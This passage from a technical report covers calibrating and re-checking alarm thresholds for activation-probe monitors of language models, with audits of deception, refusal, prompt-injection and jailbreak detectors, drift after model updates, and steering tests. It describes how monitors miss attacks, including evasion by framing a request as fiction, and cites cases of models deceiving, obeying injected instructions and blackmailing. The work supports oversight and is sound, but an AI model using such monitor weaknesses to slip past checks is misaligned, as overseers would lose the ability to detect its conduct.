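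Here $f_1(t)$ and $f_0(t)$ measure how common the score $t$ is among positives and among negatives. Youden's rule always sets this ratio to 1. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm but only 1% of cases are positive, the ratio should be 99/9, or 11. In the five-bin example, it is 9.7 in bin 4 and 3.6 in bin 5, both below 11, so neither bin is worth flagging. Suppose each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 9. In 10,000 cases, raising no alarms would miss all 100 positives, for a total loss of 900. Youden's threshold would miss about four but raise 1,678 false alarms, for a total loss of about 1,715. In de Paula and colleagues' analysis of COVID-19 antibody tests, replacing Youden's threshold with the loss-minimizing one cut the estimated loss by up to 63%.

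The costs depend on what happens after an alarm. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flags reasoning that has probably led to a wrong answer, and the system then attempts a repair. In a training run, the repairs fixed 16.1% of the wrong answers but damaged 76.5% of the right ones. Flagging therefore helps only if at least 83% of the flagged answers are wrong. When the detector flagged 600 of 1,500 answers, 544 were wrong and 56 were right, so the expected gain was

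$$544 \times 0.161 - 56 \times 0.765 = 44.7 \text{ answers}.$$

### Why one cutoff can be the wrong rule

All four rules choose a single cutoff and flag everything above it. Whether this is optimal depends on how the ratio of positives to negatives varies with the score. Flagging a range of scores catches the positives in it, but each negative in it counts toward the FPR limit. The way to catch the most positives within that limit is to flag the ranges with the highest ratio of positives to negatives first.

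By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all rules based on the score with an FPR of at most $\alpha$, the one with the highest TPR flags a case when $f_1(s)/f_0(s)$ exceeds some value $\eta$. If many cases have a ratio of exactly $\eta$, the rule flags a random share of them to bring the FPR up to $\alpha$. If the ratio rises with the score, flagging the highest ratios is the same as flagging the highest scores, so a single cutoff is optimal. If the ratio dips at the top, a single cutoff wastes part of the allowed FPR on the top scores.

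*Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) gives an example in which negatives fall evenly into three score bands, while the low, middle and high bands contain 1/18, 10/18 and 7/18 of the positives. Flagging only the high band catches 39% of the positives, and flagging only the middle band catches 56%, both at a false positive rate of one-third.

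The loss is larger in the five-bin example, where flagging bin 5 catches 41% of the positives. At the same FPR, the lemma's rule flags all of bin 4 and a random half of bin 5, and catches 75%. Flagging a random two-thirds of both bins, ignoring their order, would still catch 64%. Gneiting and Vogel quote medical researchers who call the direct use of a score with this kind of dip "irrational".

It would be tempting to raise alarms only on bin 4. The trouble is that the gain depends on the dip persisting. This is what happens if the two bins trade places in real traffic, so that 80% of bin 5 and 60% of bin 4 show the behavior:

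| Cases flagged | TPR and FPR with the dip | TPR and FPR after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Bin 5 | 41%, 11.3% | 55%, 5.6% |
| Bin 4 | 55%, 5.6% | 41%, 11.3% |
| Random half of bins 4 and 5 | 48%, 8.5% | 48%, 8.5% |
| All of bins 4 and 5 | 96%, 16.9% | 96%, 16.9% |

Users can also evade an alarm that has an upper limit by pushing the score above it. In the earlier role-play example, an alarm that fires only on scores around 2 would catch every deceptive response in the test set, but it would miss deceptive role-play, which would score 5. A user could avoid detection just by framing the request as fiction.

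Estimation error is another reason for caution. *Statistical inference for the two-sample problem under likelihood ratio ordering* (2022) estimates ROC curves and Youden cutoffs by assuming that the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. Its estimates were more accurate than those of existing methods in most of its numerical examples. The assumption is wrong if the dip is real, but it makes the operator less likely to fit a threshold to noise.

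Medicine uses two cutoffs when there is an independent reason to expect them. For example, both low and high hemoglobin in pregnancy can lead to low birth weight, so *Generalization of the Receiver-Operating Characteristic Curve to Determine the Normal Hemoglobin Range* looks for a normal range with a limit at each end. A middle-band alarm on a probe needs similar support. The dip should reappear in new data, and the operator should know its cause and have reason to think that cause will persist. Otherwise, it is safer to flag both bins and give the top one a quick second check, such as a test for role-play.

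### How many negatives a threshold needs

A threshold that flags 1% of the negatives in a sample may flag more than 1% of new ones. To guard against this, an operator can require 95% confidence that the true false positive rate is within the limit, which takes a minimum number of independent negative cases.

The strictest threshold that $m$ negative scores can support is the highest of them. Call the budget $\alpha$, and suppose that the top $\alpha$ of all negatives lie above some score $t^*$. The highest sampled score is too low a threshold only if all $m$ samples fall below $t^*$. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so the chance that they all do is $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping this chance at or below $\delta$ requires

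$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05:

| FPR budget | Independent negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This formula appears in Tong, Feng and Li's *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), which advises anyone with too few negatives to accept a larger budget or lower confidence. The other option is to collect more negatives, provided they come from separate tasks.

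With more than the minimum number of negatives, the operator can use a lower threshold. If the threshold is the $r$-th highest of $m$ negative scores, the true FPR follows a Beta$(r, m-r+1)$ distribution when scores are continuous. The operator picks the largest $r$ for which the 95th percentile of that distribution is within the FPR budget. With 100 negatives and a 5% budget, $r$ is 2, so only one sampled negative scores above the threshold. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the negative scores would leave about five above it, and the true FPR would exceed 5% much more often.

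If scores can tie, the alarm should go off only for scores strictly above the threshold, so that the guarantee stays valid. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the sample, and it does not cover TPR.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao applied this procedure to four tasks to see whether probes that rank cases well also make good alarms. For each task, Gao fitted a probe on the model's activations, a monitor that used only visible information such as text, and a joint monitor that combined the two. Each threshold had to meet its FPR budget with 95% confidence. Gao fixed the thresholds before using them on test data and required a TPR of at least 80% at both a 5% and a 10% FPR budget.

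The first task used McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. The next was to predict, before Llama-3.2-3B began its response, whether it would refuse a request. The other two involved agents running on Qwen2.5-7B. In AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would obey an instruction hidden in a tool's output. In ST-WebAgentBench, it had to predict whether an agent using a web browser would fail its task. These are the results for the joint monitors:

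| Task | Negatives for calibration | AUROC | TPR and FPR, 5% budget | TPR and FPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2%, 0.7% | 74.2%, 2.3% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9%, 2.4% | 78.2%, 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6%, 0% | 57.9%, 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

No monitor met the 80% requirement, but the reasons differed by task. For high-stakes conversations, the sample had only 69 negatives, barely above the minimum of 59, so the 5% threshold had to be the highest negative score. That threshold's false-positive rate on the test data was less than a seventh of the 5% allowed. More negatives would probably have allowed a lower threshold and a higher TPR. The refusal task had plenty of negatives, and even a 5% threshold chosen without the confidence requirement gave the activation probe a TPR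 of only 74.8%. The main problem there was that too many positives scored no higher than the top negatives.

The activations were still useful on both tasks. At the 5% budget, adding them to the text-only monitor raised TPR by 26 percentage points for high-stakes conversations and by 11 points for refusals. Some requests in the refusal test also appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8 points on the 762 that did not.

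In AgentDojo, the alarm unit was a case with ten attempts by the agent. A case counted as a false alarm if at least one harmless attempt scored above the threshold, and as a detection if at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed scored above it. The probe with the AUROC of 0.922 averaged activations over the whole prompt. It caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget and only four at the 10% budget. The alarm unit probably explains part of this low detection rate, because the threshold had to exceed the highest score from several harmless attempts in almost every calibration case.

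Gao's main AgentDojo probe, which read only the last token of the prompt, caught two of the 38 cases at the 5% budget and 20 at the 10% budget. But the 10% threshold raised false alarms in 14 (18.7%) of the 75 cases with a harmless attempt, and the joint monitor raised them in 15 (20%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The most likely explanation is that the test cases differed from the calibration cases.

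When Gao recalculated the results using only the first attempt in each case, the joint monitor's TPR at the 10% budget rose from 57.9% to 64.3%, and its FPR fell from 20.0% to 11.8%. Only 14 cases were positive when counted this way, so the 64.3% TPR is very uncertain.

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent negatives, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% budget, so the procedure set no finite threshold and raised no alarms. Gao counts this as an abstention, since a monitor that never raises an alarm automatically has an FPR of zero. The right fallback depends on which error is worse. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) limits the share of positives among the cases a system clears, and the system clears nothing if no threshold meets the limit.

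Gao also tested whether a higher AUROC leads to a better alarm. One version of the refusal probe was trained to maximize only the area under the ROC curve where the FPR is below 10%. Its overall AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing between the two versions by AUROC would have given the worse alarm at that budget. But this was an exploratory test on data Gao had already inspected, and a version trained for the 5% budget did much worse than the original, with a TPR of 57.4% compared with 71.9%.

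The audit gives stronger evidence that a probe with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm than that activation probes generally make poor alarms. It covers four tasks that Gao did not choose at random, and the AgentDojo results come from one attack on one model. The 38 positive cases were fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance, and catching none of them is compatible with a true TPR of up to about 9%. Gao did not measure the burden of reviewing alarms or blocking requests, so the 80% requirement does not show which monitors would be worth using.

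### Separate thresholds for requests and assistance

A larger study used different thresholds for different parts of a conversation. Alfano and colleagues built their cyber-misuse monitor for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The monitor is a small recurrent network, so, unlike a linear probe, it carries information from one token to the next. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a request or an action by the assistant, and labelled each one harmful or harmless. A chunk's score is the highest token score within it.

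Harmless requests and harmless assistance had different score distributions, so a single threshold would have flagged one type more often than the other. For the 5% setting, Alfano and colleagues first found a separate threshold for each type that flagged 5% of its harmless chunks. They then raised or lowered both thresholds by the same amount until at most 5% of harmless validation conversations contained any flagged chunk. They applied the 5% limit to whole conversations because one false alarm can interrupt a harmless session. Many pairs of thresholds would satisfy the same limit, and Alfano and colleagues did not test whether another pair would detect more.

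On the test set, the monitor flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations, close to the target, and detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. It also flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, mostly in conversations that contained harm elsewhere. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those conversations, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. Some of the flagged chunks may be mislabelled, since many of those that Alfano and colleagues inspected did seem harmful. The extra flags may not matter to an operator who ends a conversation at the first alarm, but they will matter to one who wants the model to continue with a safe answer.

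Counting by conversation can also make late alarms look like successes. The monitor flagged 94.1% of the 2,828 harmful conversations, but in 795 of them (28%), the first alarm came after the first harmful chunk.

Tied scores complicated the comparison with language-model monitors, which rated each chunk with a whole number from 0 to 100. Lowering the threshold by one point could add a group of tied conversations at once and exceed the budget. At the 1% setting, Alfano and colleagues could therefore let Kimi K3 flag only 23 of the 3,846 harmless validation conversations, while their own monitor flagged 38. The lemma's solution is to flag a random share of the tied cases, but they left the rest of the budget unused. This does not seem to explain Kimi K3's weaker detection, because on the test set it flagged slightly more harmless conversations than their monitor (1.2% versus 1.0%) but caught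 fewer of the harmful ones (65% versus 80%).

### How many alarms are real

Even an FPR of 1% can produce mostly false alarms if the behavior is rare. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Take the best high-stakes probe in McKenzie and colleagues' study, with a TPR of 43% at an FPR of 1%, and suppose that both rates hold in use. These are the expected results for 100,000 conversations:

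| Share of positives | Positives caught | Positives missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21,500 | 28,500 | 500 | 98% |
| 1% | 430 | 570 | 990 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 57 | 999 | 4% |

At 0.1%, a reviewer would read about 24 flagged conversations for each real one. That would be unacceptable if each alarm blocked a user, but it may be fine if an alarm only triggers a closer look. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system can flag more traffic because a flag there does not block the exchange.

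Raising precision to 50% at that prevalence would require an FPR of about 0.043%, even if the TPR stayed at 43%. Confirming with 95% confidence that a threshold meets this FPR would take about 7,000 independent negatives.

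## Checking that the threshold holds in use

An alarm's TPR and FPR apply only to the data and model version used to measure them, and either the data or the model can change once the monitor is running. The operator therefore has to measure both rates again on real traffic, and decide beforehand how far they can move before the threshold needs resetting.

### Running the check

The operator first freezes the probe's weights, its layer, the rule for combining token scores, the alarm unit and the threshold. The operator then scores fresh traffic like that the monitor will run on and measures the share of negatives that the probe flags. Anyone who adjusts the threshold after seeing the results needs another fresh sample to test the new threshold.

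The code that sets the threshold also has to compute scores the same way as the code that raises the alarm. The code for the deception probe that *Did you lie?* tried to reproduce apparently broke this rule by pooling token scores across responses to set the threshold, which inflated the reported TPR. Pooling can set the threshold too low when short responses have high scores. Suppose 95 harmless responses have 300 tokens each and low scores throughout, while five have six tokens each and high scores throughout. The short responses supply only 30 of the 28,530 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens falls among the low scores. The alarm then flags all five short responses, for an FPR of 5% instead of 1%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who built the original probe, had noted that small choices, such as which layer to use, could change its TPR a lot.

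Labelling real traffic takes work, but the operator can often track FPR without it. If a share $\pi$ of cases are positive, the monitor flags this share of all traffic:

$$\text{alarm rate} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}.$$

If at most 0.1% of cases are positive, the alarm rate can exceed the FPR by at most 0.1 percentage points. A jump in the alarm rate therefore usually means that the FPR has risen. A surge in real attacks would also raise the alarm rate, so someone should read a sample of the flagged cases.

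The trigger for recalibration has to allow for random variation in the number of false alarms. Suppose the target FPR is 1% and the operator checks 2,000 independent negatives a day, which should produce about 20 false alarms. If the true FPR is still 1%, the chance of 36 or more is below one in a thousand, and so is the chance of seven or fewer. An operator who recalibrates whenever the count reaches either limit will do so needlessly about once every two years. The upper limit would catch a doubling of FPR on about three days in four, and a tripling almost every day. The lower limit is useful because people are unlikely to report a drop in alarms.

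None of this measures TPR. Positives are usually too rare in traffic to measure it there, so the operator needs a stored set of them, with TPR measured separately for each type. If the alarm catches 40 of 50 cases of one type, the 95% Wilson interval is 67% to 89%. With 50 cases, the operator can tell that the alarm misses almost all cases of a type, but not that TPR has fallen by a few percentage points.

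A detector's accuracy at a fixed threshold can depend heavily on the type of positive. *Did you lie?* tested three detectors that read activations or output probabilities, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers. When a prompt told the model to lie, their median balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and 1 − FPR) was 0.81 to 0.85. When training had taught the model to lie, it was 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance.

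### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, made this kind of check on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to produce something it would otherwise refuse. They tested a linear probe, three other detectors that use a model's internals, and one that uses only the text. The tests covered four chat models and twelve families of attack. For each detector, they set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 curated instructions. They then applied it to harmless prompts from two collections of real users' prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat. Finally, they reset the threshold on ToxicChat prompts and measured TPR again. These are the results for the linear probe:

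| Model | FPR on ToxicChat | FPR on WildChat | Mean TPR, curated threshold | Mean TPR, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 12% to 20% of them in one collection and 15% to 26% in the other. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly explain a false positive rate of up to about 9%, but all eight rates were higher. WildChat's labels are automatic, so some of its "harmless" prompts could be attacks, but removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

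More likely, the curated prompts were too similar to the probe's training data. They came from a collection that had also supplied some of the probe's harmless training examples, and the probe scored the curated prompts lower than real users' prompts. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts transferred better to the other, though imperfectly.

Resetting the threshold lowered FPR on held-out ToxicChat prompts to between 3% and about 5%. But mean TPR fell on every model, by 36 points on Vicuna, because the high detection rates under the curated threshold had depended on flagging several times more harmless prompts than planned. With a 1% FPR target, the probe's mean TPR was between 19% and 42%, even though its mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95.

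### High AUROC and almost no detections

The gaps are larger for some attack families than the averages show. On Llama-2, the probe with the reset threshold had an AUROC of 0.88 for one family but a TPR of 0.002, so it caught one of the family's 500 prompts.

As in the earlier role-play example, the attacks can score higher than most harmless prompts and still fall below the threshold. An attack family with a TPR of zero at an FPR of $\alpha$ can have an AUROC as high as $1-\alpha$, which is 0.95 at a 5% FPR and 0.99 at a 1% FPR.

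Results for the same family varied across the other models. On Vicuna, the probe again had an AUROC of 0.88 and caught nothing, while on Mistral it had an AUROC of 0.97 and caught 47%. It also caught nothing on Llama-3, where its AUROC was only 0.59. Lowering the threshold could improve detection on Llama-2 with more false alarms, but on Llama-3 it would flag harmless prompts at almost the same rate as attacks.

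Sometimes an operator can catch a whole family by accepting slightly more false alarms. On Llama-2, a non-linear detector called MTK caught 11% of this family at an FPR of 5.4% and 100% at an FPR of 7.6%, a difference of about two false alarms per 100 harmless prompts. But ordinary error in setting the threshold could cause the same change in detection, so the operator should plot TPR against FPR for each family near the chosen FPR.

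Tehabsim and colleagues also looked at why MTK ranked these attacks so high. MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with stored harmless and harmful examples, then scores how far the resulting pattern is from the usual one for harmless prompts. On three of the four models, the attacks had fewer harmful examples among their closest matches than harmless prompts did. They scored high because they were unusual, not because they resembled other harmful prompts. A higher MTK score therefore indicates a more unusual prompt, and there is no reason to expect the score to rise with malice. Harmless but unusual prompts can also get top scores, and these count toward the allowed number of false alarms.

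### When the model changes

Updating the model can make an alarm less reliable even if the traffic stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze linear probes on two models and tested them after twelve kinds of update. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes prompts, personal information and prompts the model should refuse. Quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%. Across all updates, drops this large occurred in 57% of tests of personal-information probes but 8% of tests of refusal probes.

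Small losses in AUROC came with larger losses in TPR at strict thresholds. For the high-stakes probes, the median loss was 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 percentage points in TPR at an FPR of 1%.

FPR can also change when AUROC barely does. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze probes and thresholds set for a 1% FPR, then applied them across 16 updates between public models, testing two of the updates on a second dataset as well. FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

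A simple model explains how this can happen. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the FPR at a threshold $t$ is

$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. A threshold with an FPR of 1% lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises every score, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the cases stay in the same order and AUROC is unchanged. But the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so FPR is 15%. A wider spread has a similar effect: if $\sigma$ grows by half and the mean stays put, FPR rises to 6%.

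Shire and Kim based a check on the same idea. They rescored stored harmless prompts with the updated model, then used the mean and standard deviation of the new scores to estimate the new FPR. Counting the prompts above the threshold would be more direct, but at a 1% FPR that estimate would depend on only about ten prompts in 1,000, whereas the mean and standard deviation use every score.

In the first group of updates, across individual layers, the check based on estimated FPR flagged 92% of the cases in which FPR had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the rest. A rule based on loss of AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases in which FPR had changed that much. A general test for any change in the score distribution flagged more of them than the FPR check did, but it cleared only 54% of the rest, so it would often trigger unnecessary recalibration.

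Fine-tuning can also change a model's beliefs, in which case a frozen probe's scores may move because the probe is correctly tracking the change. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents to give them new beliefs. They used truth probes fitted on the original models to test whether the trained models still separated real people, places and things from fictional and made-up ones. When they trained the finished chat model directly, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B.

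Even on Llama, the average gap between the scores of real and made-up things shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 points, so a threshold chosen on the original model could easily misclassify them. As a control, Nutter and colleagues applied the same probes to unrelated true and false statements. The average AUROC on these statements stayed at 0.87 or above, which suggests that most of the loss on Qwen came from changed beliefs and not from a broken probe. They also intended this control to detect shifts in the probe's calibration, but AUROC doesn't change when all the scores shift together.

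### Rounding differences

A model can produce slightly different activations for the same prompt because rounding depends on the number format and on how many requests the server processes together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on three models, using linear and non-linear probes for spam and film-review sentiment.

When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts differed between two server configurations. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% differed. Rounding rarely changed a verdict directly. More often, it changed a generated token, and the two runs then continued with different text. At the twentieth token, verdicts differed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and 0.15% of cases where it matched.

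These changes favored neither class, so they had little effect on overall performance. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points, and TPR at an FPR of 1% by at most 0.34 points. An operator therefore doesn't need a new threshold for each server configuration. But someone who investigates an alarm by generating the response again may get a different verdict. Scoring a saved copy of the original text avoids most of this problem.

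Khatri recommends reporting how often two runs agree on each case, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the totals. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by only 0.31 points while 2.8% of verdicts changed. Disagreement may be more common for deception or misuse, where more cases probably lie close to the threshold than for spam.

### Finding the fault and repairing it

To narrow down why an alarm failed the check, the operator can first use the current model to rescore the stored negatives that set the threshold. The operator can then reset the threshold on fresh negatives to bring FPR back to its target, and measure TPR for each type of positive.

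| Fault | FPR on stored negatives | FPR on fresh traffic | TPR after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed traffic | On target | Off target | Needs checking |
| Misplaced threshold | Off target | Off target | Acceptable |
| Poor ranking | On or off target | On or off target | Too low |

These faults can occur together. An update may shift all the scores and also weaken the ranking, for example.

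If the traffic has changed, the operator should set the threshold on recent negatives from the new source. This would probably have fixed the problem in Gao's AgentDojo task, where false alarms went well over the 10% limit. Different kinds of traffic may need separate thresholds. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used difference-of-means probes to detect violations of written rules, such as limits on how long a company can keep personal data. They could reuse a direction in a new domain but not its threshold. With one threshold for all domains, FPR at a 95% TPR rose to between 77% and 94%.

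If an update has misplaced the threshold, the stored negatives are enough to reset it. Shire and Kim reset their thresholds on stored or new harmless prompts scored by the updated model, and the average FPR returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This requires no new labels, but it requires as many independent negatives as setting the original threshold did. Resetting may not be enough if the update has also reduced the gap between the classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that resetting thresholds on harmless prompts only partly restored accuracy after harmful fine-tuning.

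Poor ranking requires a change to the probe. If a model update caused it, the operator can realign the old probe to the new model. This involves running the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probe can read the new model. In Duan's tests, realignment repaired all 111 damaged probes. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and that a similar map restored them in all nine cases.

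Realignment can restore a probe's ranking without making the old threshold accurate again. Shire and Kim tested realignment on 27 cases, in three groups of nine. With one common type of map, AUROC held up, but the false positive rate at the old threshold was wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. The threshold therefore needs to be reset after realignment too.

Another option is to refit the probe with labelled examples from the updated model, but this may not restore all of the lost performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe while a model was trained on coding with reinforcement learning. The probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 when it was kept frozen and to 0.792 when it was refitted at each stage, so refitting recovered about half of the loss.

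If the probe ranks one type of positive poorly because its training data contained none, it needs examples of that type, but adding them can harm detection of other types. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with examples of the attack family it had missed. On Llama-3, the true positive rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the rate for that family from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

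## Testing the direction by steering at several strengths

An observed curve compares responses that scored low with other responses that scored high, and the two groups can differ in many ways besides the score. Steering changes the score on purpose. While the model runs, the evaluator adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations at one layer,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

and measures how often the behavior occurs. Plotting that rate against the steering strength $\alpha$ gives the steering curve. The direction can be the probe's weight vector $w$ or a difference of class means. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the activations the other way and should make the behavior rarer.

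Steering at a single strength gives one point on the curve, which can't show whether the effect reverses at other strengths. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* argues that safety audits should report the direction of the effect and the shape of the curve, not just the effect's size at one strength. The evaluator should test zero and several values on each side of it, over a wide enough range for the behavior to go from rare to common. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, fits a curve only if the data include at least five strengths that span at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the curve's midpoint.

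### Measuring strength by the change in score

The value of $\alpha$ means little on its own because it depends on the length of $v$. Pinto's largest strength was 4,096 for one model and between 13 and 77 for the others. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, instead state strength as a fraction of the average length of the activations at that layer. This makes pushes comparable in size, but it doesn't tell the reader how far they move the probe score. For a linear probe that reads the steered layer, the change in raw score is

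$$\Delta s = w\cdot(h+\alpha v) - w\cdot h = \alpha\,(w\cdot v).$$

If $w\cdot v$ is 0.5, a strength of 4 raises the raw score of every steered token by 2. Raw scores work better here than scores between 0 and 1, because the logistic function compresses the ends of the scale. Raising the raw score by 2 moves a score of 0.50 to 0.88, but a score of 0.88 only to 0.98.

The steering curve and the observed curve can now share an axis. Suppose the evaluator wants the steered rate at a raw score of 3. With $w\cdot v = 0.5$, a prompt whose responses normally average −1 needs a strength of 8, and one whose responses average 2 needs a strength of 2. In general, a prompt with a normal score of $s_i$ reaches the target $s^*$ at

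$$\alpha_i = \frac{s^{*}-s_i}{w\cdot v}.$$

The evaluator steers every prompt to the target score, measures how often the behavior occurs, and compares that rate with the rate among unsteered responses with the same score. Using one strength for all prompts and plotting the rate against the average steered score is simpler, but each point then mixes prompts with different scores.

For the invented five-bin probe, the comparison might look like this (the steered rates are invented too):

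| Score | Raw score | Observed rate | Steered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0% | 3% |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 1% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 60% | 34% |

Steering the same prompts through the whole range produces a gentle rise, without the jump above 0.5 or the dip at the top. The jump and dip in the observed curve would then depend on which responses happen to fall in those bins.

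When the text is fixed, steering every token equally shifts both the mean and the maximum of the raw token scores by exactly $\alpha(w\cdot v)$. But a steered model writes different text, which has different activations, so the evaluator should also record the score of each steered response.

The plot should mark the range of scores that occur in normal use, for example from the 1st to the 99th percentile. Outside that range, there is little or no observed curve to compare with the steering curve, which describes activations that the model rarely produces on its own. A push can also be abnormally large while the score stays in range. If the cosine between $v$ and $w$ is only 0.1, changing the score by a given amount takes a push ten times as long along $v$ as along $w$. A report should therefore give both the change in score and the length of the push relative to the activations.

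### Random directions and broken text

Any large push can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may stop refusing because its output has become incoherent. Steering with random vectors of the same length as $\alpha v$ helps separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the push's size. In 8,192 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and $w$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.011, so a random push moves the probe score only about 1% as far as an equally long push along $w$. If the random push changes the behavior just as much, there is no evidence that the probe's direction has a special influence on that behavior.

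Comparing $v$ with one random direction is not enough, because even if $v$ were no different from $k$ random directions, it would have the largest effect with probability $1/(k+1)$. Pinto used at least five random directions for each curve. With five, this probability is one in six, and reducing it to 5% takes 19.

Random directions can make the text incoherent at a lower strength than the direction being tested. In a blackmail test in the LessWrong post *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a strong push towards "calm" eliminated blackmail and left most outputs coherent, while random pushes of the same strength reduced the output to gibberish. Gibberish contains no blackmail, so comparing blackmail rates alone would have missed the difference. The post also reports that controls overturned three apparent results.

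The evaluator should therefore measure coherence at every strength and keep incoherent responses in the count. Suppose that at a strength of 2, 95 of 100 responses are coherent and 57 of those are deceptive. At a strength of 4, only 50 are coherent and 40 of those are deceptive. Among coherent responses, the rate of deception rises from 60% to 80%, but among all responses it falls from 57% to 40%. A report that gives only one of these rates can mislead.

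It also matters which tokens the evaluator steers. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to make an agent act more independently instead of asking the user for help. At a strength of 2, steering both the prompt and the response raised the average number of actions per task from 0.30 to 2.10. Steering only the prompt raised it to 1.16, while steering only the response left it at 0.32. An evaluator who had steered only the response might have concluded that the direction had no effect.

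The evaluator should use the same prompts at every strength and report a curve for each prompt as well as the mean curve. The evaluator can test the mean curve for a dip by comparing it with an isotonic fit, and can estimate the uncertainty by resampling prompts, keeping each prompt's results at all strengths together.

### Why one token can rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of a steering curve in a simplified language model. In this model, a fixed matrix turns the steered activations directly into one number for each possible next token, called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the logit of token $z$, where $M(z)$ is a constant. If the token's probability was $p(z)$ before steering, it becomes

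$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

For a difference-of-means direction, $M(z)$ is the average of $\log p(z)$ over the contexts with the target concept, minus its average over the contexts without it. It is positive for tokens that are typically more likely when the concept is present.

Because probabilities must add up to 1, a token can gain only if others lose. Differentiating the formula gives

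$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\left[M(z)-\bar M(\alpha)\right],$$

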